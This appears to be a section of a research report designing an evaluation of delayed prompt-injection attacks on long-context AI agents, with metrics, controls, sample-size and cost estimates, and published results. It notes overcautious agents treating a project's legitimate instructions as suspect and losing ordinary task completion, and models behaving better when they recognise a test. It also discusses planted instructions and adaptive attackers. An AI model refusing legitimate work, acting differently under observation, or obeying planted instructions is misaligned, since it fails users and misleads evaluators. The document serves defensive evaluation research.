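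The defences sometimes made agents worse at ordinary tasks. The explicit instructions in INFUSE reduced the share of tasks that Gemma-3-12B completed by 16.9 percentage points, and the labels reduced it by 18.3. An overcautious agent may treat a project's legitimate instructions as suspect. Yet the same explicit instructions raised task completion by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, perhaps because these agents no longer spent effort on the attacker's task. Since the effect differed so much between models, Gemma's loss looks more like a flaw in how particular models respond to warnings than an unavoidable result of better security.

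An agent that resists an attack may still fail to finish its task. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.4% of the injections in INFUSE, but its task completion fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. The published tables for Anthropic's probes show how many attacks the probes stop but not how often they interrupt harmless work, so their effect on ordinary users is harder to judge.

Users want an agent to remember a request such as "when the report arrives, send it to the finance team" and carry it out hours later, but a planted instruction can have exactly the same form. Blocking every delayed action would remove the danger along with much of the benefit of better recall, so a useful defence has to track who gave each instruction. The labels in INFUSE do this crudely, and about a quarter of the attacks still get through.

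## How an evaluation could settle the question

Most experiments so far recorded whether the model followed a planted instruction, but not whether it could still recall the instruction. The few that measured both tested rules from a legitimate user and did not vary who gave them. A more decisive test would place the same item at the same position in the context in three forms: a fact to retrieve, a delayed instruction from someone with authority, and the same instruction from someone without authority. Researchers have already tried most parts of this design separately.

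### One item in three forms

Suppose an assistant works through a long project thread with messages from the user, the project lead and an outside supplier. In the fact form, the lead mentions that copies of the March report belong in a folder called Cedar, and the tester later asks for the folder's name. In the authorised form, the lead asks the assistant to save a copy of the report in Cedar once the user says it is finished. In the unauthorised form, the supplier makes the same request. The trigger is the user saying that the report is finished, and a program checks whether a copy appears in the folder.

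The user also has to set a rule at the start, for example that the assistant should act only on requests from the user or the lead. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. The lead's message has authority because the user delegated it to the lead, regardless of any claim to authority in its text. Both messages should be in the same thread, because moving one to a web page would change the format as well as the author.

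Saving a copy is harmless, so a model might do it for anyone. The tester should repeat the test in a simulated environment with actions that matter more, such as sending a file outside the company, which the lead could legitimately request.

Two papers offer precedents for this kind of matching. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) keeps the task, the source and the location of an injection fixed and varies only the planted content. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes pairs in which the same directive comes from different sources. A pair counts as correct only if the model behaves properly both times, so a model that always obeys or always ignores the directive fails. A model could even follow the directive more often when it comes from an unauthorised source. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that some models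 gave text from a tool more weight than they should, and speculates that this is because tools are usually a source of truth in training.

The design also needs controls like those in *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models act on something a user mentioned earlier. One control removes everything between the earlier mention and the trigger, to confirm that the model can do the task. Another gives the trigger without the earlier mention, to confirm that the model isn't guessing. A third makes the action unnecessary before the trigger arrives. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort acted in 98.2% of the ordinary cases that called for action, but correctly stayed silent in only 43.9% of the cases that didn't. Similarly, in *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), methods that helped agents catch more due tasks often also made them act at the wrong time.

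### Length, position and distance

When the trigger comes last, the length of the context is the amount of text before the item (its position) plus the amount between the item and the trigger (its distance). The tester can therefore set only two of the three independently. Moving an item through a prompt of fixed length, for example, also changes its distance from the trigger. Four placements are enough to separate the effects of length and distance.

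| Tokens before the item | Tokens between item and trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 2,000 | 502,000 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first two rows differ in length but not in distance. The second and third differ in distance, with almost the same length.

Adding text before the item also moves the user's opening rule further from the trigger. The tester should run every placement twice, once with the rule only at the start and once with the rule restated just before the trigger, in words that don't mention the item. If extra text raises unauthorised compliance only when the rule is not restated, the model is probably failing to recall the rule or giving it too little weight. If it raises compliance in both versions, length itself is the more likely cause.

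The number of turns should stay constant, since even a one-turn delay made injections more successful in Szczepaniak and colleagues' experiment. The filler also needs an exact token count, because Gamage's neutral tool descriptions averaged 620 tokens and the cloud-computing ones 482, a difference of nearly 2,800 tokens over 20 descriptions.

A long context can also stop a model from answering at all. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Claude Haiku's refusal rate on questions with a false premise rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. A low attack success rate at that length could mean that the model was doing very little, rather than resisting the attack. The authorised form guards against this misreading, because a model that has stopped responding will also fail to do what the lead asked.

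### What to report

Recall is the share of trials in which the model can report the item. The tester should report compliance separately for authorised and unauthorised instructions, both for all trials and for only those in which the model can report the item. The authority gap is authorised compliance minus unauthorised compliance. The table shows three invented models with the same attack success rate.

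| Measure | Robust model | Forgetful model | Passive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (%) | 98 | 12 | 98 |
| Authorised compliance (%) | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Unauthorised compliance, or attack success (%) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unauthorised compliance given recall (%) | 10 | 83 | 10 |
| Authority gap (points) | 80 | 1 | 2 |

An attack success rate of 10% does not distinguish the robust model from the forgetful or passive one. The forgetful model follows almost any instruction it remembers, so a new version with better recall would be far more exposed. The passive model rarely acts on a delayed request from anyone, which makes it of little use for long tasks.

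The authority gap can also mislead. Suppose that, of the instructions it recalls at the trigger, a model obeys 90% of the authorised ones and 30% of the unauthorised ones. If it recalls half of each kind, compliance is 45% and 15%, a gap of 30 points. If it recalls all of them, compliance is 90% and 30%, a gap of 60 points. The wider gap could be mistaken for better judgement, even though attack success has doubled. Unauthorised compliance divided by authorised compliance is one third in both cases, because recall is a factor in both rates, as in the exposure formula, and cancels out. Testers should report this ratio alongside the gap.

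A single success rate can hide why attacks fail. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) classified 14,560 runs of an agent system. According to one of its two judges, 68.4% of the runs ended in an explicit refusal, and in another 21.6% the planted text reached the model but the attack did not succeed even partly. Forgetting could explain some of that 21.6%, but it is unlikely to explain the refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) points out that the timing of a refusal also matters. A model that objects as soon as it reads a planted instruction leaves a warning in its context, which may help it when the trigger arrives.

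Pulipaka and colleagues say they measured the stages of a memory attack separately because testing only the memories each model saved would have left 15 agent-action cases for the later stages with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its results would then mostly have reflected its failure to save memories. The 2,000-token placement in the three-form design solves this problem because nearly any current model will recall the item there.

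If an evaluation calculates a rate over only some of its runs, it also needs to report how many runs that was. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The defence cut attack success against a Qwen3-30B agent from 98.8% to 33.6% of valid runs, but the share of runs that were valid also fell, from 99.8% to 77.4%.

### Checking recall without giving a reminder

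Asking about the folder before giving the trigger would remind the model of the instruction. Asking afterward avoids this, but a model that has just saved the file can read the answer from its own action. The tester can avoid both problems by copying the session just before the trigger, then giving one copy the trigger and the other the recall question. Because models don't respond the same way every time, the tester should sample several answers from each copy and treat recall as a rate for that case.

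Zhang and colleagues added their recall questions to identical dialogues in this way, and GPT-4o answered at least 98% of them correctly at lengths of up to 100,000 tokens. Over the same range, the share of cases in which it acted on the information without being asked about it fell from over 90% to under 40%. Accuracy on recall questions is therefore an upper limit on how often a model will retrieve the information at the trigger.

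The drop may be smaller for delayed instructions, which usually state what to do. Most items in *TriggerBench* were passing remarks, such as where the user had put something. When the user also asked for a reminder, GPT-4.1's success on one type of task at 40,000 tokens rose from 31.5% to 80.6%.

The recall check should begin with a broad question, such as which requests in the thread are still open, followed by questions about the folder and who made the request, since a model might recall the words but not the sender. The authorised form adds a behavioural check. If the model carries out the lead's request when it is placed at a given position, it can evidently connect the trigger to an instruction there.

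With an open model, the tester could also look for signs of recall in the model's internal activity, without asking it anything. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), detectors trained to recognise an injection or attack-related concepts sometimes gave higher scores to failed attacks, probably because a model that clearly recognises an attack can also reject it. A strong signal may therefore be evidence of recall, but not of compliance.

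The tester should first confirm that the model received the planted text. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rechecked a reported attack success rate of 62.8% for a small Llama model and found it was actually zero. The original test software had failed to deliver some of the planted text and had scored the results incorrectly. In the corrected test, the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

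### Two versions of one model

The strongest comparison would use two versions of one model that differ only in long-context training. A developer could continue training one copy of a base model on long texts and another on the same amount of short text, then give both identical safety training. The second copy needs the short text because any further training can change a model's behaviour.

The two versions should comply equally often at 2,000 tokens. If they don't, the training changed more than long-range ability. If they match there but differ at 500,000 tokens, long-context training is the likely cause. The older version must also fairly often fail to recall the item at the longer distance, or there will be no improvement in recall to study. For that reason, GPT-4o would be a poor choice at 100,000 tokens, and a better one would be Qwen2.5-7B, which seemed to miss requests in the middle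 of a 20,000-token prompt in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*.

Published studies come close to such an evaluation but leave out a necessary part. *From 128K to 4M* (2025) extended the context window of an 8-billion-parameter model to one, two and four million tokens, and these versions would be useful to compare. But the training did not address safety, so any change in compliance could arise because the extra training weakened earlier safety behaviour.

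Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on general long-context examples mixed with different kinds of safety data. With one standard set of short safety examples, Llama's average score on general long-context tests rose from 35.2 to 37.1, and its share of safe responses to long inputs rose from 43.2% to 44.7%. Qwen's changes were even smaller. The results show no sign that long-context training made the models less safe, but the training improved their long-context ability only slightly. The study also did not include a model trained on the long-context examples alone, and its benchmark does not test delayed instructions.

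Another of their comparisons shows that the length of the safety examples matters. With the same questions and answers, Llama responded safely 50.4% of the time when the examples were short and 54.5% when they came with long contexts. For Qwen, the figures were 59.1% and 63.7%. An experiment that holds safety training fixed therefore has to hold the length of its examples fixed too. If the examples are short for both versions, the experiment tests what happens when a developer extends the context window but not the safety training. A third version with long safety examples would show whether the longer examples solve any problem this reveals.

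A regression across released models is easier to run and covers the systems people use. But it has the same problem as the system-card comparisons, because newer models tend to have both better recall and more training against injection. With 20 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold should be even higher because models from the same developer are not independent. Outsiders also reach many models through services that may add their own filters.

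Outsiders can run the controlled comparison only on open models, and a result from a small one may not hold for the leading systems. Developers could run it on their own models. A regression could then test whether the same relationship appears across more models.

### LC-Inj-SQuAD, an existing paired benchmark

Phan and colleagues also built LC-Inj-SQuAD to measure the effect of length on the same cases. They started from 900 short encyclopedia passages, each with a question and a planted instruction. GPT-5.4-mini found the sentence that answered the question, then expanded the text on either side into long passages that stayed on topic without giving away the answer. This produced 694 usable pairs of short and long versions. The long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

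The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over five attacks, first for the short version and then for the long one. In the "warning" condition, the prompt began with a warning not to follow instructions in the text. In the "repeated request" condition, the user's question appeared again after the text.

| Model | No defence | Warning before the text | Repeated request after the text |
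|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.2, 87.4 | 89.8, 85.5 | 61.6, 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5, 75.5 | 43.1, 81.4 | 29.4, 25.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5, 73.5 | 70.5, 71.4 | 32.6, 27.7 |

Without a defence, length made little difference. But for Llama-3.1-70B, the warning helped a good deal in short texts and not at all in long ones, while repeating the request worked at both lengths. We would expect this pattern if a model lost track of the warning but still found the attack. However, Phan and colleagues did not test whether the model could still report the warning, and 4,900 tokens is a short span for a 70-billion-parameter model to forget it in. The warning hardly helped the other two models even in short texts, so they had little protection to lose in long ones.

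About 200 of these long texts would fit into a one-million-token window. At 4,900 tokens, most current models will recall a lone instruction almost every time, so the benchmark can't show what happens when recall improves. It also lacks a delayed trigger, an authorised form and a recall question. A sensible way to start the larger test would be to add these parts and extend the same pairs to 100,000 and then a million tokens.

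### How many trials it takes

Suppose the true attack success rate is 10% in one condition and 15% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

trials in each condition. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. Many of the studies described earlier are much smaller. With the 100 cases per task in *LongPIBench*, the margin of error on a single rate can reach 9.6 points, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

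Measuring compliance given recall takes more trials, because only trials in which the model recalls the item count. If it recalls the item 45% of the time, the tester must run about 1,500 trials to get 680 usable ones. A change in the authority gap is also harder to detect, since it combines the uncertainty of four rates. If authorised compliance stays at 80% and unauthorised compliance rises from 10% to 15%, the tester needs about 1,700 trials for each rate.

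Testing the same cases in both conditions can reduce these numbers. Only the pairs with different outcomes then carry information about the change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared models' decisions on paired inputs and found different outcomes in 5–20% of pairs. Detecting a five-percentage-point change takes about 630 pairs if 20% of them differ and about 310 if 10% do, so the 694 pairs in LC-Inj-SQuAD would be enough in either case.

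Repeating each case also makes smaller differences detectable. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one sample per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeats can't make up for a narrow set of cases. Kim and colleagues ran each many-shot experiment five times with the examples in a different order, but always with the same 50 requests.

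Cost is the main obstacle at long lengths. Three forms, four placements and two versions of the rule make 24 conditions. At 680 trials per condition, the test needs about 16,000 trials. The trials average about 500,000 tokens each, so the total is roughly eight billion tokens for each model version. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that is about $41,000, not counting recall questions or repeats. The recall questions should add little to the cost if the service can reuse text it has already processed. A tester on a smaller budget could keep all three forms and drop the placement with text on both sides of the item.

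### Attackers, judges and models that recognise a test

A test that uses only a fixed attack can miss an effect of text length. Phan and colleagues' defence keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. With this defence on Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time in both short and long texts. Attacks by someone who knew how the defence worked succeeded 4.8% of the time in short texts and 23.2% in long ones. The three-form test should therefore include an attacker who adapts to each model version separately, gets the same number of attempts on each, and practises on cases that are not in the final test. Where possible, the authorised form should also use the adapted wording, so that it differs from the attack only in its author.

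Judging errors can also look like an effect. A judge that is right 97% of the time on both successes and failures would report a true attack success rate of 1% as about 4%. The two judges in the DeepSeek study nearly agreed on full successes, at 5.6% and 5.3% of runs, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. A judge's verdicts can also change when it judges the same material again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) takes 5% as the typical share that change for Claude or Gemini.

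These errors may grow with length. *LongGuard* (2026) found that safety classifiers' detection of unsafe content fell by 50 points on average as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the unsafe part. A judge that reads the whole session could therefore miss a larger share of successful attacks in long contexts and make length look protective. Checking the result with a program, as Mittal and Gamage did, avoids this problem. If a judge model is necessary, it should see only the agent's actions and final response.

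A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. An instruction unrelated to the surrounding text is easy to identify as planted, and a supplier's odd request looks more like a test than a lead's ordinary one. If models become suspicious mainly in the unauthorised form, the measured authority gap will be too large. Realistic sessions with filler on the same subject as the instruction should reduce the problem. The tester can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test and report the results with and without those trials, although a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

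### Results that would support each view

The table applies the design to the five views set out earlier. "Older" means the versions without long-context training, and "newer" means those with it. The ratio is unauthorised compliance divided by authorised compliance.

| View | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is the bottleneck | At long distances, both kinds of compliance rise by the same factor in the newer version, so the ratio stays level | Authorised compliance rises and unauthorised compliance does not |
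| Recall also keeps the guard | The ratio falls in the newer version, and restating the rule lowers it more in the older one | Restating the rule helps both versions equally |
| Perceived authority decides | The ratio is low at every length and depends on who sent the message | The ratio climbs towards 1 with distance, though the model can still name the sender |
| Demonstrations teach a pattern | With length fixed, more demonstrations raise compliance | Compliance depends on length, whatever the number of demonstrations |
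| Length weakens safety | Text before the item raises unauthorised compliance even with the rule restated | That text has no effect once the rule is restated |

Testing the view about demonstrations requires separate trials. These could use the same two model versions and vary the number of demonstrations while keeping context length the same.

The ratio of unauthorised to authorised compliance could fall in the newer version while attack success still rises. Suppose that at 500,000 tokens, authorised compliance goes from 40% to 90% and unauthorised compliance from 12% to 18%. The ratio drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Better recall would then have helped the model distinguish the lead from the supplier, but also made it follow the supplier's instructions 50% more often.
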